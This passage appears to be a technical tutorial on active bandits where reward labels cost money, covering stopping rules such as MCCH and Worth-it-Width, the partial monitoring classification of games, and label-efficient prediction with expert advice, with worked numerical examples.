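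The agent can't use the formula for a fixed gap on its own, because it doesn't know Δ. A logarithmic label budget set without knowing Δ can work very badly. An agent that has bought about log t labels by round t needs roughly e^(1/Δ²) rounds to collect 1/Δ² labels, which is about 72 billion rounds for a gap of 0.2.

An algorithm can achieve both rates without advance information about which kind of problem it faces. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) presents one for the version of the problem in which the agent can pay to see any arm's reward. The algorithm's regret is of order (ck log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(T log k) in the worst case, and of order max(c, 1) × k log k × log T/Δ² when the gap is fixed and one arm is uniquely best. It achieves both rates by adjusting how often it queries as its choice of arm becomes more settled.

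## How can an agent tell when to stop paying?

Unlike Fixed-N, an agent that uses its labels as they arrive can stop querying early when one arm is clearly better, but it needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough. In a simple bandit, the agent should make all its queries first, so it has to stop only once.

### Why all the queries come first

For any plan, there is another that is at least as good and makes all its queries first. Suppose an agent plans to pull arm a without a query in one round and arm b with a query in the next. The agent learns nothing from the unqueried pull, so it could query arm b first. Swapping the two pulls changes neither the expected reward nor the query cost, but the agent now has the label from arm b before the unqueried pull and can switch to another arm if the label suggests one. The swap therefore never makes the plan worse and sometimes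 improves it, and repeating it moves every query to the front.

As Tucker and colleagues point out, an agent that applies a fixed, deterministic rule to its labels can't resume querying once it has stopped, because its labels no longer change. An agent that decides at random, as in information-directed sampling, can resume, but the swap shows that it gains nothing by doing so.

The swap relies on several assumptions. The arms' average rewards must stay the same, since otherwise old labels go out of date. Every round must present the same choice, without contexts that could make a label more useful in some rounds than in others. A label must be available in every round, and its cost must not change over time. The agent must also know T. If it guesses T and doubles the guess when the task runs longer, the extra rounds can make querying worthwhile again. Schur and colleagues prove that even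 when the cost differs between arms, an agent loses nothing by querying first and then stopping.

The agent's problem now resembles what statisticians call selection, which means gathering evidence about several options at a cost and then choosing one. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (2025) studies a version in which each sample has a cost and a poor final choice is penalized. In an active bandit, the agent repeats its final choice in every remaining round, so a query cost of c with T rounds left is like a cost of c/T for a single choice. The agent also gives up some reward whenever it queries an arm it thinks is worse.

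### Why the exact answer is out of reach

If every reward is 0 or 1, the agent's belief about an arm depends only on how many 1s and 0s it has seen from that arm. In principle, it could list every combination of counts for all k arms and work backwards from the last round to find the best decision for each. Krueger and colleagues put the number of combinations at about T^(2k) for T rounds. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is 10¹⁶. Excluding combinations that require more than 10,000 observations still leaves about 4 × 10¹⁴. For six arms, the formula gives 10⁴⁸.

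In some ordinary bandits, the best policy is to pull the arm with the highest Gittins index, a score that depends only on that arm's history. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows why no such score works when evidence has a cost. In its example, an agent chooses among three options, X, Y and Z. X is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, Y is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and Z has a known value. Before choosing, the agent can pay 0.2 to learn the exact value of X or Y.

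If Z is worth 0, checking X first gains 0.05 on average over choosing immediately, and checking Y first gains only 0.0125. If Z is worth 1, the gains are about 0.14 for X and 0.20 for Y, so the agent should check Y first. An agent that finds Y is worth only 0.25 can then take Z and get 1 instead. Scores for X and Y that ignore Z would rank them in the same order whatever Z is worth.

### Valuing one label at a time

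A method that takes less computation is to check whether one more label would be worth its cost if it were the last. An agent that does this is called myopic, and it tends to stop too early.

Suppose the agent's beliefs about the mean rewards of arms A and B are Beta(4,2) and Beta(2,2) distributions. The mean of Beta(a,b) is a/(a + b), so the agent expects 0.667 per pull from A and 0.5 from B. Observing a reward of 1 adds one to a, and observing a 0 adds one to b. One success on B would raise its mean to only 0.6, and one failure on A would lower its mean to only 0.571. No single observation can change the agent's choice, so a myopic agent values every query at zero and stops querying, however many rounds remain.

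Two successes on B would raise its estimated mean reward to A's. A third would raise it to 5/7, or 0.714, which is 0.048 more than A's. The probability of three successes in a row is 1/2 × 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.2, so three labels are worth 0.2 × 0.048, or about 0.0095 per remaining round. With c = 2 they cost 6, and pulling B three times instead of A loses another 0.5 in expected reward, so they break even at about 680 rounds. If the agent instead stops pulling B after the first failure, it buys 1.8 labels on average, loses only 0.2 in expected reward and breaks even at about 400 rounds.

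Hay and colleagues prove that in selection problems, an optimal agent would buy more evidence whenever a myopic agent would, so a myopic agent may stop too early but never too late. They also prove that an optimal agent buys, on average, at most as many observations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one observation. In the example, knowing both arms' true averages would add about 0.052 per round. If 680 rounds remain, the agent should buy no more than about 18 labels on average, and if fewer than 39 remain, it shouldn't buy any.

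In tests by Hay and colleagues with 25 options, the myopic agent quickly reached a point where no single observation could change its choice, so lowering the cost of observations further didn't help it. A "blinkered" agent, which plans any number of observations of one option but ignores the possibility of observing the others, had the lowest regret. It would find the plan of querying B until the first failure. Its planning is also far easier, because it compares one uncertain option with a fixed alternative. Hay and colleagues prove that for rewards of 0 or 1, the best plan in this comparison never needs more than 1/(4c) − 3 observations, where c is the cost of each. Replacing c with c/T, for a query cost of c = 2 and T = 10,000 rounds, gives a limit of 1,247 observations. That leaves fewer than 800,000 combinations of success and failure counts to consider for each alternative.

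### The multi-step knowledge gradient

Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, use the term knowledge gradient for the amount by which an observation is expected to improve the agent's best option. They give a formula for the value of several observations of the same arm, assuming that beliefs and noise both follow normal distributions. Let s² be the variance of the agent's belief about an arm's average reward, and σ² the variance of the noise in one label. The standard deviation of the change that m labels will make to the agent's estimate is

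σ̃(m) = s² / √(s² + σ²/m).

If d is the estimated difference between this arm and the best of the others, the value of m labels per later round is

ν(m) = σ̃(m) × [φ(z) − zΦ(−z)], where z = d/σ̃(m).

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. With r rounds left, m labels are worth buying if (r − m) × ν(m) exceeds m times the sum of the query cost and the reward given up per label.

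For arm B in the example, s² is 0.05, σ² is 0.2 and d is 0.167. For three labels, σ̃(3) is 0.146 and z is 1.14, so ν(3) is 0.0093, close to the exact value of 0.0095. The table shows the results with 1,000 rounds left and c = 2.

| Labels from B (m) | Value per later round, ν(m) | Total value | Total cost, with lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 1.98 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 9.27 | 6.50 |
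| 4 | 0.0119 | 11.82 | 8.67 |
| 10 | 0.0196 | 19.42 | 21.67 |

One label isn't worth its cost, four gain about 3.2, and ten are too many. The normal approximation is least accurate for a single label. It gives a value of 0.002 per round when the true value is zero, because it includes outcomes that a reward of 0 or 1 can't produce.

Powell and Ryzhov describe the total value of m labels as an S-curve in such cases. The first few labels add almost nothing, the next few add much more, and later ones add less and less. Their KG(*) rule chooses the m with the highest average value per label, ν(m)/m, which is 3 for arm B. Because of the S-curve, an agent with many arms can also spread its labels too thinly. Frazier and Powell write in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that when many options look identical, it is often better to ignore some of them. In one example from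 *Optimal Learning*, an agent has 50 very noisy measurements to divide among 50 options, and the best plan is to pick eight options arbitrarily and measure only those.

### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues propose a simpler rule, the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH). It compares the cost of enough labels to change the agent's mind with the regret the agent expects if it never queries again. The estimated number of labels is

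m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 × minᵢ((nᵢ + 1)Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉},

where nᵢ is the number of labels from arm i, Δ̂ᵢ is its estimated gap from the favourite, and the minimum is over the other arms. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The agent queries if

c × m̂ < α × (expected regret from committing now),

where α is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to query. The square in the formula makes sense because random fluctuations in a sum of m labels grow only as √m, so overcoming a lead twice as large takes about four times as many labels.

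Suppose an agent has two arms and 10,000 rounds, with c = 1, α = 1 and a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), for each arm. After 20 labels from each arm, it has seen 12 successes on one and 8 on the other. The estimated gap is 0.18, so m̂ is 30. The expected regret from committing is roughly 75, so the agent keeps querying. After 30 labels from each arm, it has seen 18 successes on one and 12 on the other. Now m̂ is 68 and the expected regret has fallen to roughly 35, so the agent stops. Its posterior still gives about a 6% chance that it has picked the worse arm.

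The estimate m̂ can be far off when there are few labels. If the beliefs about A and B in the earlier example came from a uniform prior, B has had two labels and m̂ is 1. But changing the agent's choice would take at least two more labels (a success on B and a failure on A), or three if they all come from the same arm.

Schulze and Evans adapt MCCH to tasks with many steps, which the agent repeats over a series of episodes. Their agent queries whenever

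cμ < E × (Q_max − V̄).

E is the number of episodes left, Q_max is the return per episode of the best policy that the evidence still allows, and V̄ is the return of the best policy the agent knows. The largest total reward possible in an episode serves as an upper bound on Q_max. The number of labels needed to make the agent change its policy is hard to estimate, so a constant, μ, replaces it, and the designer has to tune μ. For example, suppose c = 0.5, μ = 4, the maximum return is 1, and the known policy earns 0.8. If the agent uses the maximum return for Q_max, it queries as long as more than 10 episodes remain, even if no policy can earn more than 0.8.

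Schulze and Evans found that this version of MCCH queried far too much without careful tuning. They tuned it separately for each kind of task, but used a single setting for the rule that queries each action in each state the first N times. MCCH still had a lower average return than that rule in eight of nine comparisons. On 25 randomly generated tasks, MCCH averaged 48.5 and the rule averaged 55.7.

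### Worth-it-Width

Tucker and colleagues' Worth-it-Width algorithm relies on probabilistic guarantees instead of a prior. For each arm, the agent keeps a confidence interval for the average reward that extends √(2 log(2kT/δ)/nᵢ) on either side of the observed average. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true average in every round.

Telling apart two arms with a gap of Δ takes at most about 8 log(2kT/δ)/Δ² labels, and always pulling the worse arm loses TΔ. The cost of the labels equals this loss when Δ is

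w = (8c log(2kT/δ)/T)^(1/3).

The worth-it width, w, is the gap between two arms below which finding out which is better may cost more than picking the wrong one. For 10,000 rounds, two arms, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 13.6 and w is about 0.22.

In each round, the agent provisionally chooses the arm whose interval has the highest lower end. It then subtracts that lower end from the upper end of every other arm's interval. The largest difference is the most it could lose per round by committing now. If that difference is at most w, the agent commits. Otherwise, it queries either the provisional choice or the other arm with the highest upper end, whichever has fewer labels.

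After 30 labels from each of two arms, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the intervals extend 0.95 on either side of the averages. The possible loss per round is therefore 1.35 − (−0.35) = 1.7, although two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. MCCH has already stopped. If the averages stay the same and the labels are split equally, Worth-it-Width stops after about 610 labels from each arm. With two identical arms, it would need about 2,200 labels from each, or 4,400 in total, which is more than the 3,460 that Fixed-N buys.

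Tucker and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret is at most of order kc^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. This bound has the best possible dependence on c and T, but it grows in proportion to the number of arms, k, while the regret of Fixed-N grows roughly as k^(1/3).

They also tested the algorithm with parts removed. An agent that pulled arms by UCB and queried until the intervals separated did about as badly as one that queried every time, because UCB rarely pulls the worse arm, so that arm's interval stays wide. Choosing the less-observed arm fixed this, but without the threshold w the agent still did much worse when the gap was small.

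### How the rules compare

Krueger and colleagues tested MCCH on arms with rewards of 0 or 1 over 10,000 rounds, at query costs of 2 and 50. Every method used DMED, an ordinary bandit algorithm, to choose arms. They compared MCCH with a multi-step knowledge gradient that used normal approximations, random querying with probability 1/t, and a rule that stopped querying once DMED was selecting only one arm. MCCH never quite beat the other methods, but its performance suffered less when the query cost changed.

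On a six-armed bandit whose best arms had average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, with c = 2, MCCH had slightly lower average regret than fixed stopping times. Choosing α mattered much less than choosing when to stop. This is useful because a designer can't find the best stopping time without already knowing a lot about the arms.

Tucker and colleagues ran MCCH and Worth-it-Width in the same two-armed tests as Fixed-N, with a query cost of 1 and between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds. The arms had average rewards of 0.5 + Δ/2 and 0.5 − Δ/2. They ran each method 20 times per setting, with UCB choosing the arms for MCCH. They also tested Delta Max Regret, which queries if one more label would reduce an upper bound on future regret by more than c. It did at least as well as Worth-it-Width throughout, and much better when the gap was small.

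MCCH did better with small gaps and short horizons, and Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps and longer horizons. Tucker and colleagues attribute this to MCCH committing earlier and choosing the wrong arm much more often. MCCH stops querying when the average expected loss is small compared with the cost of changing the agent's mind, which can leave a substantial chance of error. The other two rules use upper bounds on the loss, so they keep querying until even an unlikely mistake would lose little reward.

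Committing early saves many labels, and a mistake loses little when the gap is small or the horizon is short. But with a gap of 0.5 and 100,000 rounds, one wrong commitment loses about 50,000. If that happened in one of 20 runs, it would add 2,500 to the average regret. Worth-it-Width, with its labels split equally, would need about 690 labels to settle the same choice, for a total regret of about 860.

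## Why does paying for feedback slow learning down?

Minimax regret, the regret that the best algorithm can guarantee on the hardest instance, grows as √T in an ordinary bandit and as T^(2/3) in an active bandit. The theory of partial monitoring attributes this difference to how the agent gets its information. An ordinary agent loses almost nothing while it compares two nearly equal arms, but an active agent pays the full query cost for each reward it observes, however close the arms are.

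### Losses and signals

A partial monitoring game has a learner and an opponent, which can simply be chance. In each round, the learner picks an action and the opponent picks an outcome. The loss matrix L gives the learner's loss, and the feedback matrix H gives the signal the learner sees. Each matrix has a row for every action and a column for every outcome. The learner knows both matrices in advance, but sees neither the outcome nor the loss. As before, regret compares the learner with the best single action.

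*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates this with a spam filter. The filter can put an email in the spam folder, put it in the inbox or ask the owner whether it is spam. The filter loses 1 for a wrong guess and c for asking.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | Signal if spam | Signal if legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam folder | 0 | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
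| Inbox | 1 | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Ask | c | c | "spam" | "legitimate" |

With c = 1/4, this is the same game as Lattimore and Szepesvári's costly matching pennies. Renaming the signals doesn't change the game, as long as each action still lets the learner tell the same outcomes apart. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) shows that more familiar problems fit the same format. If H equals L, the learner sees exactly the loss it suffers, and the game is a bandit. If every action gives a different signal for every outcome, the learner has full information.

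### Cells and neighbours

Suppose a fraction p of all email is spam. The expected loss is 1 − p for the spam folder, p for the inbox and c for asking. An action's cell is the set of outcome distributions for which no other action has a lower expected loss. With c = 0.3, the inbox is best for p up to 0.3, asking is best from 0.3 to 0.7, and the spam folder is best above that. With c = 0.6, asking is never best, because the better of the two guesses has an expected loss of at most 0.5. The cell for asking is then empty, and the other two cells meet at p = 0.5.

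Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border. With three or more outcomes, the cells are many-sided shapes that must share a full face, not just a corner. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012) explain in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* that a learner needs to compare only neighbours, because any action that isn't the best has a neighbour with a smaller loss. The comparison is difficult near a border, where two neighbours are almost equally good.

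### Local and global observability

To compare actions a and b, the learner has to estimate the difference between their losses from the signals it sees. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of actions, there is a weight function w such that

L(a, x) − L(b, x) = Σ_d w(d, H(d, x)) for every outcome x,

where the sum runs over all actions d. A learner that plays each action d with probability π(d) can then use w(d, signal)/π(d) as its estimate. Any one estimate may be far off, but on average it equals the true difference.

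In the spam filter example, the loss from putting an email in the inbox is 1 higher than from putting it in the spam folder if the email is spam, and 1 lower if it is legitimate. Weighting the answer "spam" by 1, "legitimate" by −1 and blanks by 0 reproduces this difference, so the game is globally observable.

Local observability is stricter because, for each pair of neighbours, it allows nonzero weights only on those two actions and on any others that tie with them along their whole shared border. It holds when c = 0.3, because each guess has asking as its only neighbour and the owner's answers are enough to compare the two. It fails when c = 0.6, because the two guesses are neighbours and both return only blanks.

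The learner doesn't have to be able to estimate the losses themselves. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) gives the example of a duelling bandit, in which the learner picks two options and incurs the sum of their losses, but sees only the difference between those two losses. This game is locally observable, although the learner never finds out how large the losses are.

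Local observability matters because it reduces the loss per observation when the gap between two actions is small, which is when the learner needs many observations. Telling apart two actions with a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. If the observations come from the two actions themselves, each one loses at most Δ, for a total of about 1/Δ. Choosing the worse action in all T rounds would lose ΔT, and the smaller of 1/Δ and ΔT is never more than √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the worst gap is 0.01 and the loss is about 100. If each observation instead loses a fixed amount of 1, the total is 1/Δ², and the worst loss rises to the 464 calculated earlier for the active bandit.

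### The four classes

The classification theorem sorts every game with finitely many actions and outcomes into one of four classes.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret grows as | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever the outcome | 0 | A spam filter that can ask for free |
| Easy | Locally observable, but not trivial | √T | An orchard that tastes some of its apples |
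| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | A spam filter that pays more than 1/2 per answer |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | A spam filter that can't ask |

The orchard example comes from *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011). The orchard can sell an apple untasted, which loses 1 if the apple is rotten, or taste it, which loses 1 if the apple was good and could have been sold. Only tasting reveals whether an apple is rotten. Tasting is also the better choice when most apples are rotten, so when slightly fewer than half are rotten, it loses only slightly more on average than selling.

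No finite game has a minimax regret that grows as, say, T^0.6. At a typical point on the border between two neighbouring actions, any other action either ties with both or is worse by a fixed amount. Learning which of two nearly tied actions is better therefore adds almost no regret, adds a fixed amount per observation, or is impossible.

A game's class depends on what the learner's payment buys as well as on what the learner observes. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that answers each prompt with either a weak, almost free language model or a strong one that costs 1 per prompt. The service finds out whether the weak model was right only if it pays for the strong one. This is the apple-tasting game again, and it is easy because the payment also buys a better answer for the user. A service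 that pays a reviewer to grade an answer it has already sent gets only information, as does an active RL agent that pays to observe its reward.

### How the theorem took shape

Lattimore and Szepesvári date the study of partial monitoring to a 1999 paper by Rustichini. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2001), in *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss*, then proved that in any finite game, either some algorithm keeps regret to about T^(3/4) or every algorithm has regret proportional to T in the worst case. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues lowered the T^(3/4) bound to T^(2/3). They also showed that no algorithm can do better in a variant of label-efficient prediction, where a forecaster has to ask for the correct answers. Since bandits allow √T, they asked which other games allow regret to grow more slowly than T^(2/3).

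Antos and colleagues solved this for almost all games with two outcomes, using a test that is easy to apply by hand. It involves discarding every action that is never best and listing the rest in order of their loss on one of the outcomes. If two consecutive actions both reveal nothing, the game is hard when some action, even a discarded one, reveals the outcome, and hopeless when none does. In the spam filter with c = 0.3, asking sits between the two guesses. With c = 0.6, asking is never best, so it is discarded and the two guesses become consecutive, which makes the game hard.

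In 2011, Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári extended the result to any finite number of outcomes, assuming that they are random draws from a fixed distribution. Foster and Rakhlin then gave an algorithm for outcomes that an adversary picks in advance. Bartók and colleagues combined these results in 2013, but in the adversarial case they had to leave out degenerate games, which contain two actions with identical losses or an action that is best only where it ties with others. Asking at a price of exactly 1/2 is an example of the latter, since it is best only when half of all email is spam, and then both guesses do just as well.

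Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification in 2018 by covering the degenerate games, and corrected mistakes in earlier proofs. They showed that the spam filter with c = 1/2 is an easy game. A year later, they removed the last logarithmic factor from the upper bound for easy games.

### The active bandit as a matrix game

Krueger and colleagues note that an active bandit with k arms is a partial monitoring game with 2k actions, because the agent can pull each arm with or without querying its reward. If there are two arms and each gives a reward of 0 or 1, an outcome is a pair of rewards, with the left arm's first. The loss is 1 minus the pulled arm's reward, plus the query cost c if the agent queries.

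| Action | Loss at (0,0) | Loss at (0,1) | Loss at (1,0) | Loss at (1,1) | Signals, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, no query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥ |
| Right, no query | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥ |
| Left, query | 1 + c | 1 + c | c | c | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Right, query | 1 + c | c | 1 + c | c | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

A queried pull always loses exactly c more than an unqueried pull of the same arm, so the two queried actions are never best and their cells are empty. Of the two unqueried pulls, left is better when (1,0) is more likely than (0,1), and right is better when (0,1) is more likely. The cells of these two pulls fill the whole space of outcome distributions and meet where (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely, so the two pulls are neighbours. No other action ties with them on the border.

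Both neighbours return a blank whatever happens, so any weights on their signals add up to the same number for every outcome. But the difference between their losses, left minus right, is 0, 1, −1 and 0 across the four columns. Because no single number matches all four values, the game isn't locally observable.

Queried pulls provide the missing information. If a payoff of 1 from the right arm has weight 1, a payoff of 1 from the left arm has weight −1, and every other signal has weight 0, then the weights add up to the right arm's payoff minus the left arm's. Across the four possible outcomes, this difference is 0, 1, −1 and 0, as required. The agent can't see both payoffs in the same round, but it can average the payoffs it observes from each arm separately. The active bandit is therefore globally observable but not locally observable, which puts it in the hard class.

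Lowering the cost of a query from 0.6 to 0.3 makes the spam filter problem easy. The active bandit stays hard at any query cost above zero because the actions that include a query have empty cells, meaning they are never optimal.

### What changes when queries are free

When c = 0, a queried pull has the same losses as an unqueried pull of the same arm. The two therefore tie along the border, so local observability allows weights on the queried pulls' signals, and the weights above work. The game is then easy, and its minimax regret grows as √T, as in an ordinary bandit.

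Zhang and Tewari (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*, warn against deleting an action because another has the same losses, since the two may give different signals. Here, deleting the pulls that query the reward would leave the learner with no feedback and make the game hopeless.

A ranking problem shows how useful it is to get feedback without affecting the score. A system ranks a fixed set of items, and human annotators judge whether the few at the top are relevant. If the score counts how many pairs of items are in the wrong order, a game with ten items is hard unless the annotators judge at least nine of them. If the score counts only how many of the top n items are relevant, the game is easy even when the annotators judge just the first item. The order within the top n doesn't affect this score, so the system can learn about any of those items by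 putting it first.

### What the classification leaves out

The classes describe the hardest instance of a game, and a particular instance can be much easier. In an example from Bartók and colleagues, a seller names a price to each buyer and learns only whether the buyer accepts. Suppose the possible prices are £1, £2 and £3. To compare £1 with £2, the seller needs to know how many buyers would pay £1 but no more, which is the drop in sales between the two prices. To compare £1 with £3, the seller also has to separate buyers with a limit of £1 from those with a limit of £2, and only offers at £2 can do that. The game is therefore hard. But an algorithm that Bartók and colleagues published in 2012 keeps regret to about √T if the distribution of buyers' limits stays away from borders like the one where £1 and £3 tie as the best price.

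An active bandit can't avoid the slowdown this way, because comparing any two arms requires paying for feedback. The problem becomes easier only if the best arm is clearly better than the rest, in which case regret can grow as slowly as log T.

The classification also does not depend on the size of c. An active bandit is classed as hard whether a label costs 0.001 or 20,000, although over 10,000 rounds an agent should query every time at the lower cost and never at the higher one. Ignoring constants, c^(1/3) T^(2/3) exceeds √T only when T exceeds 1/c², which is a million rounds if c is 0.001. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about partial monitoring algorithms, which are designed for the best growth rate of regret in T and do not account for the size of the query cost.

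The theorem is also limited to games with finitely many outcomes. Two arms with whole-number scores from 0 to 100 have 10,201 outcomes, and real-valued payoffs have infinitely many. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* proves that the four classes don't cover every game with infinitely many outcomes. For any exponent between 1/2 and 1, there is a game whose minimax regret grows at essentially that power of T.

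The classes still apply if losses and signals depend linearly on the unknown quantities, as in an active bandit, where the unknowns are the arms' average payoffs. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* proves this for finitely many actions, up to logarithmic factors, and lists continuous actions as an open question. Di Gennaro and colleagues obtain the √T and T^(2/3) rates when an adversary chooses the losses. The division into easy and hard games also applies when the learner sees some context before acting, such as the text of an email. For hard games of this kind, Balagopalan and colleagues achieve the T^(2/3) rate with a form of ε-greedy exploration.

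Whether a game is "hopeless" depends on the standard of comparison. If a spam filter can't get feedback, no algorithm can match the better of the two guesses, but guessing at random still classifies half of the emails correctly on average. Rustichini's original definition of regret compares the learner with the best it could do given the information in the signals, and under that definition no finite game is hopeless.

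### Algorithms for hard games

Krueger and colleagues point to PM-DMED as an algorithm with the best possible rate when there are finitely many possible rewards. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring*, designed it for stochastic games, in which chance draws every outcome from the same distribution. The algorithm keeps exploring until, for every outcome distribution q that would make a different action best,

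Σ_i N_i × D(p̂_i ‖ S_i q) ≥ log t.

N_i is the number of times the learner has played action i, p̂_i gives the observed frequency of each of that action's signals, and S_i q gives the frequencies that q predicts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If q were true, the chance of seeing data like these would be roughly e to the power of minus the sum, so requiring the sum to reach the threshold lowers the risk of a wrong choice to about 1/t. The algorithm searches for the way to reach the threshold that loses the least.

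In an active bandit, an unqueried pull adds nothing to the sum, because the observation is blank under every q. The agent's evidence must therefore come from labels, and the amount it needs doesn't depend on what they cost. In round 10,000 the threshold is 9.2, even if a single label costs more than the agent could ever gain from it.

PM-DMED also plays every action about √(log t) times, including ones whose losses look too high for them to be useful. Komiyama and colleagues justify this with a game in which two actions reveal the same information at slightly different losses, and only a third action, with a higher loss, can show which of the two has the lower loss. Playing the third action a few times can therefore reduce the loss from later exploration.

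In tests, PM-DMED had much lower regret than earlier algorithms over long runs, including on a five-price version of the seller's problem. The proven guarantee is for a slightly modified version, PM-DMED-Hinge, which was the first algorithm with regret of order log T on hard games and has the best possible constant in front of the logarithm. However, both versions must solve a difficult optimization problem as they run, and they rely on the outcome distribution staying fixed.

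Tsuchiya and Ito's method doesn't need that assumption. With paid observations, its regret grows as log T if the outcomes are random and one action is clearly best, and as T^(2/3) if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The same rates hold in every globally observable game without degenerate actions. The method forces some exploration in every round and balances the regret from errors in the estimated losses, from settling on an action slowly, and from the forced exploration itself. It also covers cases in between, such as when outcomes are random but an adversary has altered a few.

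## What if rewards keep changing or labels are capped?

An agent that collects all its labels first and then stops querying won't notice if the rewards change later. The most cautious model of change lets an adversary choose the rewards in every round, knowing the agent's algorithm and all past events but not the agent's future random choices. Even then, the agent can keep its regret to order c^(1/3) T^(2/3), provided it chooses at random when to query.

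### Prediction with expert advice

The basic results come from a problem called prediction with expert advice. In each of T rounds, a forecaster follows one of N experts, which can be people, models or fixed actions. The outcome then gives every expert a loss between 0 and 1, and the forecaster takes the loss of the expert it followed. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from, and measures regret against the single expert with the lowest total loss over the T rounds.

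If the predictions are yes or no and one expert is never wrong, but the forecaster doesn't know which, the forecaster can follow the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Each time this majority is wrong, the forecaster rules out at least half of those experts, so with ten experts it makes at most three mistakes.

The exponentially weighted forecaster works even when no expert is perfect, because it lowers an expert's weight after a mistake instead of dropping the expert. It gives expert i a weight of e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is that expert's total loss so far, and follows each expert with probability proportional to its weight. The learning rate, η, controls how quickly the weights fall as losses grow. With the best η, the forecaster's expected regret over T rounds with N experts is at most √(T ln N / 2), or about 107 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds.

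### Buying labels by coin flip

In label-efficient prediction, a variant that Helmbold and Panizza proposed, the forecaster sees only m of the T outcomes. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) gives matching upper and lower bounds for this problem. Each label reveals the loss of every expert. If a reviewer labels a message as spam, for example, the forecaster can tell which experts were right, including those it did not follow.

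The forecaster should not query on a predictable schedule. Suppose one expert always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and the adversary knows which 400 of 10,000 rounds the forecaster will query. In those rounds, the adversary picks the outcome by tossing a fair coin. In the other 9,600, it makes every outcome 1 or every outcome 0. The forecaster sees only coin tosses in either case, so it predicts the same way in both. In at least one case, it is wrong in at least 4,800 of the 9,600 rounds on average, while one of the experts is right in all of them. Querying only at the start has this weakness, and so does a deterministic rule that reacts to its labels, because an adversary that knows the rule can work out when the next query will come. An overseer who checks work on a known timetable has the same weakness.

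Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's forecaster therefore flips a biased coin in each round and queries with probability ε = m/T. When it queries, it records each expert's loss divided by ε. When it doesn't, it records 0 for everyone. This correction is called importance weighting. With 400 labels for 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.04, so the forecaster records an observed loss of 1 as 25. For a true loss of ℓ, the average record is

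0.04 × 25ℓ + 0.96 × 0 = ℓ.

The estimate is unbiased in every round, whatever happened before, because the adversary has to fix the outcome before the coin lands. Recording unseen losses as 0 doesn't bias the estimate, because scaling up the observed losses compensates.

The drawback is noise. If an expert is wrong in half of the 10,000 rounds, its estimated total loss is 5,000 on average but typically misses by about 350. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the expected regret is at most

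ln N/η + ηT/(2ε).

The first term is the loss from turning away from bad experts too slowly, and the second is the loss from reacting to noise. Setting ε = m/T and choosing the best η gives

Regret ≤ T√(2 ln N / m).

For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and 400 labels, this bound is about 1,073, ten times the bound with full feedback. Seeing only one outcome in 25 accounts for a factor of five, the square root of 25. The remaining factor of two comes from a looser proof, since even with labels in every round (m = T) the formula gives 215, compared with 107 for the full-feedback bound.

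Dividing the bound by T leaves √(2 ln N / m), so the bound on average loss per round depends on the number of labels, not the number of rounds. With 400 labels, the average loss is at most 0.107, whether the task lasts 10,000 rounds or a million.

No forecaster can do much better. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider two experts and an outcome that is 1 with probability either 1/2 + 1/(4√m) or 1/2 − 1/(4√m), each equally likely. With m = 400 labels, these probabilities are 51.25% and 48.75%. The forecaster can't reliably tell which probability is correct, and its expected regret is at least 0.14T/√m, or 70 over 10,000 rounds. The outcomes come from a fixed distribution, so regret must grow at this rate even on some stationary problems. An adversary can increase it by at most a factor that doesn't depend on T or m.

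### Keeping to the cap

Because the queries are random, a forecaster that uses 400 labels on average will sometimes use more. To stay within the cap with 95% probability, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi lower ε so that the forecaster uses about 341 labels on average. They also prove a bound on the regret itself, not just its average, that holds with the same probability. In the example, that bound is about 9,270, which is little help when the largest possible loss is 10,000.

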